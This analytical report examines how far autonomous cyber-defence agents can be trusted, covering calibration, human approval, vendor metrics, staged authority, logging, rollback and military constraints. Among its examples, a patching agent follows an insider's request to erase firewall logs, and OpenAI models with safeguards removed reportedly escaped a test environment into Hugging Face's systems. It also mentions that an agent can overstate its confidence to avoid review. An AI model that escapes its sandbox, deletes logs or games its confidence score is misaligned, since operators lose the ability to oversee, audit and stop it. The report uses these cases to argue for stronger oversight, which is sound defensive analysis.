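Security analysts have a harder time learning how far to trust a score, because they may wait days to find out whether an alert was real, or never find out, and drift can change what the score means in the meantime. It is therefore safer to give them an accurate figure than to expect them to correct a bad one in their heads.

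### Percentages, words and the strength of the evidence

Intelligence agencies often express probability in words. Dudman and Bull cite an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyber-attacks. Such phrases are risky without agreed definitions. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that colleagues who had jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

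British assessors now use a standard scale in which "almost certain" means at least about 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75%, and so on down to "remote chance", about 5% or less. This works well for a briefing, where a figure such as 83% would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

A verbal probability scale works less well for automated responses, because many of the thresholds lie at the ends of the scale. In the supply-server example, the operator should ignore an alert if its probability is below 0.6% and ask a person if it is higher, but "remote chance" covers both cases. "Almost certain" covers probabilities on either side of the 97% needed to isolate the vital server without asking. The software should compare numerical probabilities with numerical thresholds and use words only as a supplement.

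Labels can also describe the wrong kind of uncertainty. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes to label alerts "high uncertainty" when the probability of attack is between 45% and 55%, and "low uncertainty" when it is below 35% or above 65%. But the analyst has to decide whether to close the alert or escalate it for further investigation, and the system recommends escalation from 9.1%. An alert at 9% would be labelled "low uncertainty" even though it is almost exactly on the borderline. A proposed safety rule, which escalates "high uncertainty" alerts even if they fall below the threshold, could never have any effect, because all alerts with that label are already above 9.1%.

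Intelligence analysts distinguish likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which they rate as high, moderate or low depending on the quality and quantity of their sources. A US intelligence directive, ICD 203, forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence because readers confuse them. Most security products use "confidence" for what an intelligence analyst would call likelihood.

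Cyber defenders would benefit from seeing the probability of a compromise separately from the strength of the evidence behind it. Suppose two servers each have a 60% chance of being compromised. The first estimate is based on three independent sensors and hundreds of similar past cases, and the second on one log that an intruder could have edited. If the operator has to act immediately, the expected losses are the same for both. If there is time for another check, checking the second server is more useful, because new evidence could easily move its estimate to 10% or 95%. A display could show "60% likely, weak evidence" along with the missing source.

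### The British trials with military users

The UK's programme on autonomous cyber defence, which ran from 2022 to 2025, included work on how people and agents should share decisions. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes a console that the company Tulpa built for managing defence agents at several levels of autonomy. Tulpa first interviewed more than ten military stakeholders. Users then tried out whole workflows in simulated incidents, in which they set an agent's policy, monitored the agent, corrected it while it ran and reviewed its actions. The aim was to plan a move in stages from current practice to fully automatic defence.

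Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) confirms that military users evaluated the prototypes to explore how different autonomy modes could build trust and encourage adoption. Neither account gives results, such as how often users corrected a mistaken agent in each mode. Encouraging adoption is also a different goal from appropriate reliance, because a mode that made users comfortable could make them less careful. In 2025, QinetiQ, which ran the programme's testing, still listed teamwork between agents and operators among the areas that needed more work.

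The programme published more about explanations than about confidence figures. BMT and Mind Foundry built a display for cyber incident responders, with a step-by-step view and a review of the whole incident. It included SHAP scores, which estimate how much each input pushed an agent towards or away from an action. Participants could use the surrounding context to work out why an agent had acted, but they struggled to interpret negative SHAP scores and wanted a simpler summary. They responded better when the listed factors matched what they thought should matter, and they needed the explanation more when they disagreed with the action.

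That preference is risky because an explanation can match an analyst's expectations even when the action is wrong. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, stresses that evaluators must judge an agent's performance separately from the quality of its explanation. In another project in the programme, Decision Lab built a tool for finding malicious insiders. Its clear interface let users question the model about each case, but the model was poor at identifying malicious behaviour.

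Cambridge Consultants trained a second neural network to explain the actions chosen by the first. It could, for example, attribute a change in access rules to a suspected denial-of-service attack and point to heavy traffic on a particular link. Frazer-Nash reports that adding these explanations didn't reduce the agent's performance. But because a separate network produces the explanation, evaluators need to check that the stated reason for an action is the real one.

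### Does human approval make a response safe?

Requiring human approval is the most common safeguard against wrongful responses, and it stops some of them. In Bono's trial, analysts agreed with 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and 88% of the right ones. Suppose an agent recommends 100 isolations, 80 of them correct. Reviewers who behaved the same way would approve about 70 of the correct isolations and 11 of the wrongful ones. This would nearly halve wrongful responses, but precision would rise only from 80% to about 87%, well short of the 97% required for the vital server.

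The same rates weaken the case for asking a person about a single alarm on an ordinary night. Asking reviewers like Bono's would lose about 14 points on average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reviewer and 15 for ignoring the alert. The 14-point estimate is probably too pessimistic for the supply server, because the planted emails were hard to judge. Nearly half of the analysts who never saw the agent's verdict also called the harmless email malicious. Still, an organisation should measure how accurate its own reviewers are before relying on them.

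Time also limits how many cases people can review. Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 alerts a day would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. At the 6.3 seconds typical of SENTINEL-RL, two people could review them all, but with almost no checking. Human approval is practical only if few cases reach a person. *Human in the Loop*, from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), calls human approval vital but warns that it may not scale, because people respond too slowly.

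Better agents can make the reviewer's job harder. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, warns that attention wanes and skills decay when people mostly watch displays. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 99 recommendations in 100 are right, a reviewer who approves everything will appear to perform well until the wrong one comes up.

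Incentives may also favour approval. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders who overrule the AI and are wrong may seem reckless, while those who follow it can say they used the most advanced tool available. Oktenli worries that the record then shows a human decision when the person only signed off on the AI's recommendation. Supervisors can't tell the two apart from a record of approvals, but they can occasionally insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers accept. Promptly telling reviewers which recommendations were wrong would also give them the feedback that helped Li and Steyvers' participants learn.

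Defenders of human approval reply that people know things the system doesn't. An operator may know that colleagues are moving the supply software tonight, or that a convoy leaves at dawn. Frazer-Nash acknowledges that the fixed playbooks in existing response products don't take account of the mission well. Nyberg and colleagues' test is good evidence for this reply, because human operators recognised false alerts much better than the agents did and caused far less disruption.

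Expertise alone is a weaker safeguard. In an education study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors accepted wrong AI labels 66% of the time, compared with 76% for lay people. The crew of the Vincennes were also trained professionals, and they mistakenly shot down an airliner.

The reply is therefore strongest when the reviewer has a relevant fact that the agent lacks, and enough time to use it. Before showing the agent's verdict, an approval screen could display questions that draw out such facts, such as "Is anyone working on the server tonight?" and "What would stop if the server went offline?" If the person on shift can't answer either question, the request should go to someone who can.

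## What operating records show, and how agents are given more authority

Once an agent is running, the best evidence about it comes from the network it defends, but that evidence is hard to collect. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in the blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* that an attacker can tell at once whether an exploit worked, but a defensive action often has no clear sign of success. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also reports Chismon's point that defenders act on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Operators therefore need several measures, at least two of which should count harm done by the defence.

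### What to measure on a live network

| Metric | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the attacker's first action to the first alert | Intrusions that nobody detects have no detection time, so they drop out |
| Time to respond | Time from the alert to the completed action | Quick wrongful responses lower the average |
| Containment rate | Intrusions stopped from spreading, as a share of all known intrusions | Staff may declare an intrusion contained too early |
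| Escalation rate | Alerts the agent passes to a person, as a share of all alerts it handles | A low rate can mean competence or recklessness |
| Wrongful-response rate | Actions against healthy targets, as a share of all actions that someone later checked | Staff may check only the actions that drew complaints |
| Rollback rate | Actions that staff reversed, as a share of all actions | Includes machines released after a clean-up, and leaves out mistakes nobody noticed |
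| Service lost | Hours of outage, weighted by how much each service matters | Short or night-time outages may go unreported |

Response time is easy to improve but also to misread. Suppose that analysts handle 40 real intrusions in a quarter, respond in 30 minutes on average, and isolate 2 healthy machines by mistake. In the next quarter, an agent isolates 160 machines, 30 compromised and 130 healthy, each within a minute of the alert. It passes the 10 hardest intrusions to analysts, who spend an hour on each.

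The average response time has fallen from 30 minutes to 4.5 over all 170 responses, but it is about 16 minutes over the 40 real intrusions. The wrongful-response rate has risen from 5% to 76%, and the hardest intrusions take twice as long as the old average. If each wrongful isolation does 20 points of harm, as for the supply server on an ordinary night, the 128 additional ones do 2,560 points of harm. To make up for that, the faster response would have to prevent about 85 more points of harm on each of the 30 intrusions the agent caught, nearly half of what a correct isolation prevents.

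The rollback rate is a poor substitute for the wrongful-response rate. If a system isolates 100 machines, 10 of them wrongfully, the wrongful-response rate is 10%. Staff might notice and reverse 4 of those 10, and also reconnect 60 compromised machines after cleaning them. The rollback rate is then 64% if every reconnection counts as a rollback, or 4% if only corrected mistakes count. Staff should record a reason for every reversal, and someone should check a random sample of the actions that nobody reversed.

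### What suppliers publish

Microsoft's Defender software can contain an attack without human approval. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and isolates or disables them. Microsoft defines its confidence in these actions as the precision of the detectors that trigger them, which it reports as 99% or higher on production data. Microsoft runs new detectors in an audit mode first, then releases them gradually.

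This definition is unusually clear, and 99% would exceed even the 97% needed to isolate the vital supply server without asking for approval. But the percentage is of detector hits, so a hit can count as correct even if the software then contains a healthy machine along with the compromised ones. Microsoft also judges correctness itself, by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation between products and expert classification. If the signals that triggered an action also help to classify it, some errors will be counted as successes.

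Microsoft's description does not give the number of actions, errors or reversals, or the share of attacks that the system missed. At 99% precision, 10,000 containment actions would include about 100 wrongful ones. The description also does not break the 99% figure down by type of machine. If 98% of the actions were on office computers, with a precision of 99.5%, and the other 2% were on servers, with a precision of 75%, the overall precision would still be about 99%. An operator who relied on that average for the supply server would expect about one action in 100 to be wrongful, when the rate for servers would be one in four.

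Microsoft uses a separate framework for critical assets such as domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a network. Customers can exempt particular machines and accounts from automatic containment, although Microsoft advises against it because exemptions leave gaps in protection. For a server whose loss would stop an operation, an exemption seems reasonable until the customer has evidence about servers of that kind.

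Microsoft also describes how automatic isolation stopped an attack on one customer, QNET. Microsoft chose this example, and one success is not evidence of how often the feature isolates healthy machines.

CrowdStrike (2025) reports that its Charlotte AI agreed with the company's own expert analysts on more than 98% of decisions about whether an alert was real, a figure that does not cover containment. CrowdStrike's datasheet calls this agreement "+98% accuracy", but agreeing with analysts is different from being correct. If the analysts are right 95% of the time, a system that agrees with them on 98% of yes-or-no verdicts could be right 93% to 97% of the time. The agent also learned from millions of triage decisions, in close collaboration with the same team, so it may have learned their mistakes.

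The agreement rate also depends on the mix of alerts, which the announcement doesn't give. If 98% of the alerts were false, a program that called every alert false would also reach 98% agreement. The mix also matters because Khanna and colleagues' research system, from the same company, came much closer to its target for malicious verdicts than for harmless ones.

CrowdStrike also says the agent saves customers more than 40 hours of work a week. It calculated this by multiplying the average number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each, rather than by timing analysts. That implies about 480 alerts a week. At 98% agreement, the agent and the analysts would disagree on about ten of those, and the saving shrinks if staff check the agent's work to find them. Customers can let the verdicts trigger automatic actions, such as isolating a machine, within limits they set, but the announcement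 has no figures on how those actions turned out.

Neither company's figure measures how the system behaves when someone deliberately tries to trigger it. Enriquez (2026) warns in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* that attackers could trigger automated containment to disable an organisation's own access.

### How one change can fail on many machines

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its Falcon security software, which runs deep inside Windows. The software tried to read data that wasn't there, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was a routine release of security content, not an AI decision, but it shows how much damage a faulty defensive change can do when it reaches everyone at once.

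CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A rollback fails if it depends on a machine that is too damaged to carry it out.

A success rate would have given little warning, because one bad update among thousands of good ones barely changes the share of updates that work. The harm depends on how many machines receive the bad update. CrowdStrike afterwards began to release such updates in stages, and a response agent can make changes the same way. To change a setting across the 10,000-machine network, an agent could start with 50 machines of different kinds and check that they still work before continuing to the rest.

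False alerts can also reach many organisations at once. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* describes a code fault in a Defender update that produced false ransomware alerts for about two hours. An agent allowed to isolate any machine that showed signs of ransomware could have caused outages at many organisations by acting on those alerts, and each decision would have looked justified on its own.

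### Granting authority in stages

The usual approach is to give an agent more authority only after it has performed well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases and reducing them after failures. It doesn't specify how much evidence each phase requires. The table combines its advice with the thresholds and sample sizes from earlier sections.

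| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up | Evidence for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | Propose actions to an analyst, who decides | Complete logs, and no proposals outside the permitted list | Analysts accept planted errors |
| Silent run | Record what it would have done, without showing anyone | For each action, the lower end of the 95% range for precision is above the response threshold | A new model version or a major change to the network |
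| Low-impact action | Block one address, quarantine a file or isolate a spare laptop | Wrongful responses match the silent run, and rollback works in drills | Precision falls clearly below the threshold, or a rollback fails |
| Wider action | Act on more kinds of machine, at more hours | Separate evidence for each new kind of machine and time of day | An outage of a critical service, or an action missing from the logs |

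The silent run provides the cleanest comparison because analysts can't be swayed by a verdict they don't see. Someone still has to decide who was right when the agent and the analysts disagree. Suppose that in three months the agent would have isolated 120 servers, and the analysts isolated 70 of them. Reviewers later confirm that those 70 were compromised, as were 20 of the other 50. The agent's precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 82%. That is enough for ordinary servers, where the threshold for acting without asking was 50%.

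If the organisation had treated the analysts as always right, it would have estimated the agent's precision at 58%, with an interval starting just below 50%, and turned the agent down. The estimate can also be too high if the agent and the analysts make the same mistake, so reviewers should examine a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

A silent run can't show whether the agent's actions would have worked. Once an analyst isolates a machine, the attack takes a different course, so the agent's later proposals respond to a situation shaped by the analyst's actions rather than its own. Only the agent's first decision in each incident can be fairly compared with the analyst's. Evidence of whether the agent's actions work has to come from the next stage, which is a good reason to begin that stage with actions that do little harm.

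As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents in office hours, when more people can watch, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible, but a good daytime record is only partial evidence of how an agent will perform at night, when backups and software migrations make healthy machines look suspicious. While the agent acts by day, it can also run at night without acting, which gives the organisation night-time evidence before it extends the agent's hours.

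An agent may never earn authority over actions it rarely proposes. If it proposes isolating a vital server only once a month, the roughly 100 correct isolations in a row that it needs would take more than eight years, and both the agent and the network would have changed long before then. Drills on a realistic copy of the network can provide some of the missing evidence. Otherwise, a person should keep making the decision.

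The NCSC's framework for judging which actions to automate has five criteria, according to Martin: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one outside address for one laptop does well on all five. Isolating the supply server is technically easy to reverse, but it affects every unit that orders fuel, and its consequences depend on what those units are doing that night. Chismon suggests starting with even safer uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

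An agent shouldn't decide when it needs permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators. An agent that reports its own confidence can avoid review by overstating it, so separate software should calibrate the score, compare it with the response threshold and release the command only if the score meets the threshold.

For moderate-stakes decisions, the same guidance suggests approval by several agents, and for high-stakes decisions it adds human approval. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than it looks if the agents share a model or read the same logs.

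### What logs must record

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct what the agent knew, what it did and who allowed it. For each action, and for each alert the agent closed, the log should contain:

- the evidence exactly as the agent read it
- the confidence score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and its instructions
- every tool the agent used and what the tool returned
- the command, its target, and the state of the target beforehand
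- the name of anyone who approved the action, and how long they had the request open
- the time of any reversal and the reason for it
- the final verdict on whether the response was right, and who reached it

Saving the evidence is necessary because running a language-model agent again after an incident may not reproduce its decision. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that such an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice. The versions matter for a similar reason. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists versioned policies, traceable tool use and logs that reveal tampering among the requirements for accountability.

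The agent must not be able to edit its own record. The allied guidance gives the example of a patching agent with broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

The log also has to identify the agent. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems. Defender marks each incident in which it has intervened and lists the action for analysts. The directory's records are less clear, because Microsoft's identity product by default disables accounts through the domain controller's system account. An investigator searching those records has to look for accounts that a domain controller disabled, and then work out why.

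### What rollback must restore

A reversal has to reach every place where the action took effect. If a company keeps a user's account both on its own servers and in Microsoft's cloud, Defender disables it in both, so staff restoring it need to check both. Isolation poses a different problem because a machine without a network connection can't receive the command to reconnect. Microsoft's isolation feature leaves a connection to its security services open and lasts only for a limited time. This limits the damage from a mistake, but a wrongful isolation that expires on its own may never appear in the rollback figures.

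Reconnecting the supply server would restore its network access but not its service. Staff would still have to restart programs that had stopped, re-enable the accounts those programs use, and find requests that failed during the outage. Some units may have sent a request twice, so staff would also need to remove duplicates before a depot shipped double the fuel. Drills should measure the time until orders flow correctly again, because that time determines the harm from a mistaken response and therefore the threshold for acting.

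Microsoft tells customers to undo a wrong automated response, report the error and adjust the alert. If the cause is not corrected, the agent may isolate the same machine again an hour later.

Some actions have permanent effects. Shutting down a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. Deleted logs and wiped disks are lost unless a copy exists. An agent can't recall data it has sent outside the organisation, or undo an attacker's knowledge that they have been detected. The allied guidance recommends prior human approval where an error would cause serious harm, and lists system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples.

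Operators may also have to roll back the agent itself. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches and a return to the last known safe state in its standard for government agents. Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't reconnect the machines that the newer version isolated, so staff need a list of those actions and have to review each one.

The off switch has to work even when an agent finds ways around its limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards deliberately turned off, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and then entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough in such a case. The NCSC's interim advice is to be able to quickly cut both the agent's network access and its connection to the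 model that makes its decisions.

### The six requirements and the missing thresholds

Lohn and colleagues wrote their 2023 report for two research centres, CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute and CSET at Georgetown University. They used interviews with experts in and outside government to draw up six requirements for a trustworthy system. The last column suggests evidence an operator could ask for.

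| Requirement | What the system must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Keep working as threats change | Results against attackers absent from its training |
| Auditability | Record its decisions and reasons for later review | An outsider reconstructs a past incident from the logs alone |
| Directability | Let people redirect or stop it | Timed shutdown drills |
| Observability | Give operators an accurate, current picture of the network and of its own performance | The seven live metrics, by type of action |
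| Security | Resist theft, leaks and compromise | An attack test on the agent and its control channels |
| Transferability | Work on networks that differ from the one it trained on | A silent run on the operator's own network |

The six requirements describe what a system should be able to do, but not how well. Lohn and colleagues asked policymakers to address this by setting authorisation thresholds, which are initial targets for capability and trustworthiness matched to the risk of the decisions an agent may make. They suggested a scale like the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles, with stricter conditions where actions are complex or errors would be serious. One government official told them that companies were setting the level of autonomy themselves, and that commercial secrecy made the companies' reasons hard to examine.

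They add that the thresholds might change with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON alert levels do. But more machines are compromised during a campaign, so a properly updated score already gives each alert a higher probability of being real, and the agent acts more often as a result. Lowering the response threshold as well would count the same danger twice. A lower threshold is justified only if a successful attack would do more harm than usual, or a wrongful response would do less.

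The 2026 guidance supplies much of the engineering detail but sets no numerical targets. It is also stricter than granting authority in stages might suggest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Taken literally, this rules out letting a language-model agent isolate the supply server by itself, however good its record. The guidance deals mainly with language models, so a fixed rule that restarts a faulty web server is largely outside its scope.

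The advice is cautious, but the published evidence gives little reason to relax it. Relaxing it would require evidence of a low rate of wrongful responses on critical servers, with the number of cases stated and the responses judged independently. Neither Microsoft's nor CrowdStrike's figures provide this. The drawback of caution is that attackers gain time whenever a response waits for a person. Another difficulty, according to the policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, is that current rules lack guardrails for automated defences whose effects cross borders.

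The British government nevertheless plans to go further with its proposed Cyber Shield, which would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the NCSC wants users to be confident that the agents can make safe, significant changes in real time. Security specialists told the magazine that old systems and slow patching would keep many organisations from working at that speed, and that weak passwords and poor monitoring cause many of today's breaches. Chismon, whose agency is building the shield, says that defence by agents can't yet be relied on and that making its actions safe enough is an unsolved research problem.

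## Why military networks are harder, and what armed forces now require

A civilian organisation that doubts its response agent can usually leave the decision to a person and accept the delay. Armed forces often can't, because a unit in the field may have no specialist to ask, and its enemy is trying to make the agent fail. The stakes are also higher. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that delayed data, cyberattacks and wrong AI outputs could all be deadly in combat. These conditions strengthen the case for letting an agent act alone, but they also make it harder to find out whether it can be trusted to do so.

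### How a mission changes the value of a machine

*179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes soldiers practising the defence of networks used to move forces, control airfields and support medical care. The importance of such a network can change within hours. A commander who hears of an intrusion therefore wants to know at once what it means for the operation, as the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* points out.

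Mission-impact measures try to answer that question with a map of dependencies. Machines support services, services support tasks, and tasks support an operation. For the supply server, staff could build the map in four steps:

1. Technicians record that fuel ordering runs on the supply server and has no substitute.
2. Logistics officers record that a convoy can't leave until its fuel order has gone through.
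3. The commander rates a missed departure at 1,000 points of harm.
4. Staff estimate how likely an outage is to cause a missed departure.

On an ordinary night, wrongly isolating the server does 20 points of harm. On the night before a convoy leaves, the same outage might have a 70% chance of making the convoy miss its departure, which would add 1,000 points. The expected harm is then 20 + (0.7 × 1,000) = 720 points, the figure used earlier for a server vital to an operation.

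The mission also changes the harm an attacker could do. Let D be the harm from the outage and X the harm from the attack if nobody stops it. Isolating a compromised server prevents X but still causes the outage, so the net benefit is X − D. If the outage does the same harm whether or not the server is compromised, the response threshold simplifies to

threshold = D / X.

| Situation | Outage (D) | Attack (X) | Threshold if nobody can review |
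|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Convoy leaving, attacker 70% likely to stop it | 720 | 900 | 80% |
| Convoy leaving, attacker certain to stop it | 720 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Convoy leaving, attacker only copying records | 720 | 200 | Never isolate |

In the last row, isolation would do more harm than the attack even if the operator were certain of the compromise. The right response also depends on the attacker's intent, which a probability of compromise doesn't measure.

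### Where mission maps fail

Suppose two servers can each handle all the fuel orders. A map that rates one machine at a time will show that losing either does almost no harm. An agent using those ratings could isolate both and stop all orders. To avoid this, the software has to recalculate the ratings after every action.

Maps also miss dependencies that nobody has recorded. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Australian defence scientists, attributes the difficulty of commanding cyber operations to three properties of cyberspace: it has so many interdependent parts that nobody can comprehend its total state, a change to a few bits can disable a system, and everything happens very fast. The paper adds that cyber operations change cyberspace itself. A response that reroutes traffic or shuts down a service can therefore make the map inaccurate when the agent needs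 it for its next decision.

Routine updates have a similar effect, because any of them could add a dependency. Axios reports that the US Army continuously updates its battlefield software and scans it for weaknesses while soldiers use it, because taking the system apart to inspect it would be too slow.

Secrecy also makes it harder to give an agent data on missions and goals, which the NATO workshop report *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* describes as essential for making sense of the agent's other measurements. The people who defend the network may not be allowed to know about tomorrow's convoy, for example. If they load the full mission map into the agent, an intruder who reads it learns which machines to attack.

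Even a rough map helps, because a commander who can't assign a numerical value to every machine can usually name the few that must stay connected at a given time. The agent can then treat those machines as off limits without being told why.

### Units that lose contact

*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) divides military systems into two groups. Office systems, and command systems in peacetime, can rely on sensors that report to a security operations centre. Weapons, communications, command systems in combat and the automated systems that run a ship need to defend themselves. A command system therefore changes groups when its unit goes into battle, and evidence gathered in peacetime may no longer apply.

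A unit can lose radio contact because the enemy jams the signal or because the unit stays silent to avoid detection. Technicians can't fully check an isolated vehicle until it returns to base. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, adds that soldiers next to the vehicle are unlikely to have the skill or time to defend its computers. The defence agent must also run on a small, low-power processor, because jamming would cut it off from a data centre. This still seriously constrains agents built on language models, since the strongest models run in data centres.

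The workshop report describes how such an agent might reach a decision:

1. It compares what it observes with patterns it learned before the mission.
2. If nothing matches well, and it has enough power and time, it uses what it has learned from recent local events.
3. If that fails, it asks a person, provided that the link works and there is time for an answer.
4. Otherwise, it works out the likely results of several actions a few moves ahead.
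5. If it still has no acceptable option, it enters a fail-safe state that people chose before the mission.

A separate review stage checks each proposed action. The fail-safe might be to do nothing, shut down, return home, self-destruct or act with less confidence than usual.

Acting on less confidence can make sense when no reviewer is available. For the supply server on an ordinary night, the confidence threshold for isolation was 50% with a reviewer available and 10% without one. But an attacker could exploit the lower threshold by jamming the link to the reviewer and planting a false alert, provoking an isolation that the reviewer would have refused. A safer rule would lower the threshold only for actions that do little harm and expire automatically.

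Another chapter of the report links an agent's independence to how much radio traffic the situation allows. The lowest level consists of reflexes, which the agent carries out without reporting and which the operator can't override. The next level is planned routines, which need an order or follow a default that the operator knows in advance. The levels above that cover actions that must wait for outside information, and tasks that the agent hands to a person or another agent. Teaching operators the defaults is sensible because they can then predict what a silent vehicle will do. Reflexes need the strictest testing because the operator can't correct them.

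### Few examples and an enemy who adapts

Calibration requires past cases with known answers, and armed forces have few they can use. According to the NATO workshop report, legal and institutional rules often keep operational data from researchers. Vehicles and other field equipment have little storage, so they may delete useful records before returning to base. The surviving records rarely show which activity was hostile, and traffic to an attacker's server can look almost identical to ordinary traffic. A 95% conformal guarantee for compromised machines needs at least 19 known compromises, but a new type of vehicle may have none.

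Exercises can fill part of the gap because the organisers know which activity is the attack, but the workshop report notes that collecting data has come second to the exercises' other aims. A short exercise can't show the habits of an intruder who stays for months, and exercise networks tend to be small. The report recommends emulated networks that produce labelled data on demand. These can supply plenty of attacks, but their designers choose how common the attacks are, so a score calibrated on them still has to be corrected for the base rate of attacks in the field.

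A military opponent also studies the defence. Kott expects enemy malware to look for the defending agent and try to destroy it, and so wants the agent to hide. This is reasonable, but if an agent leaves few traces for malware to find, friendly staff may also have trouble checking what it did.

Kott also wants agents to learn during a mission, because the enemy's malware keeps changing. They would have to learn from a handful of examples, some of them planted by the enemy. Learning also makes earlier test results less reliable, because the agent has changed since it was tested. Engineers could instead let the agent collect examples in the field, retrain it only at base, and then test it again. The agent would be easier to trust but slower to adapt, and the right balance probably depends on how long the unit is out of contact.

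### The case for autonomy

The workshop and the design by Theron and colleagues both came from IST-152, a NATO research group that began work in 2016, chaired by Kott. Kott expects a future army brigade to have several orders of magnitude more connected devices than today's, and considers a million devices per square kilometre plausible in a city. The group argues that human specialists will be scarce, often out of contact, and too slow to defend these devices, and that other intelligent machines on the battlefield, such as robot vehicles, can't survive without protection from cyberattack. It concludes that many places will have no cyber-defence at all unless it is autonomous.

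This argument establishes a need but doesn't show that an agent can meet it. Theron and colleagues predict that without such agents a NATO command system "will not survive" an encounter with a determined, technically sophisticated enemy, but they do not test that prediction. A poor defender can also be worse than none, as Nyberg and colleagues found when their agents did more harm to a network than the attack did.

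Kott would weigh the risk of breaking a friendly computer against the death or destruction an unopposed attacker could cause. Suppose that an agent on a robot supply truck detects possible malware in the truck's steering software. Deleting the software stops the truck, which does 100 points of harm. If malware is present and the agent does nothing, the enemy captures the truck, which does 1,000 points of harm. If no human is available to consult, the agent should delete the software when the probability of malware is above 10%. If the truck is carrying a wounded soldier, stopping it might do 900 points of harm and losing it 1,800, so the threshold rises to 50%.

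So Kott's comparison doesn't always favour action. It also requires someone to decide before the mission how to weigh a life against a vehicle, because operators can't make that decision once the agent is out of contact.

Kott attaches conditions to this autonomy. The agent may take destructive actions only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it runs. A human controller can observe and redirect it whenever a link exists. It can copy itself to another computer only in exceptional, specified conditions, and only within a friendly network. Kott also wrote in 2018 that AI couldn't yet operate intelligently in such a complex environment. Progress since then has made part of that judgement out of date, but better reasoning doesn't solve jammed links or deliberate deception.

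### Objections and replies

Some of the strongest objections come from the workshop report itself. Its chapter on operating conditions leaves open whether agents in places with unreliable communications are worth the extra training, new procedures and certification they require. They probably are where a simple, tested automatic response would help, such as restarting a program from a clean copy. The case is less clear for an agent that plans long sequences of actions.

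A chapter on preventing "killer robots" weighs the harm an agent can do, and how far that harm can spread, against the need for the agent. The spread is easy to underestimate. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed for one isolated target, escaped and had unintended effects elsewhere. The usual safeguard is to restrict the agent, for example by physically separating it from any weapon so that it can't fire even if it goes rogue. Physical separation is more convincing than a software limit, which a capable agent may find a way around, as OpenAI's models did when they left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. But a tightly restricted agent may be unable to do its job.

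Groups of agents can also fail even when each agent behaves sensibly. The report describes hypothetical network gateways that each slow down traffic when a single source suddenly sends much more than usual. In an emergency, many units send urgent messages at once, all the gateways slow down, and the network fails when commanders need it most. The chapter proposes giving the gateways different decision rules, as human operators would have, and testing whole groups in a realistic environment. Elsewhere, the report suggests letting three separate versions of an agent vote on each action, although this helps only if the versions make different mistakes.

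Each agent is also a new target for the enemy. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Wayne Sok, who manages the US Army's defensive cyber products, argues that having many vulnerable agents on the network would make matters worse if an adversary attacked them. The Army is therefore asking suppliers for secure design, but it will need adversarial tests to confirm that they have delivered it.

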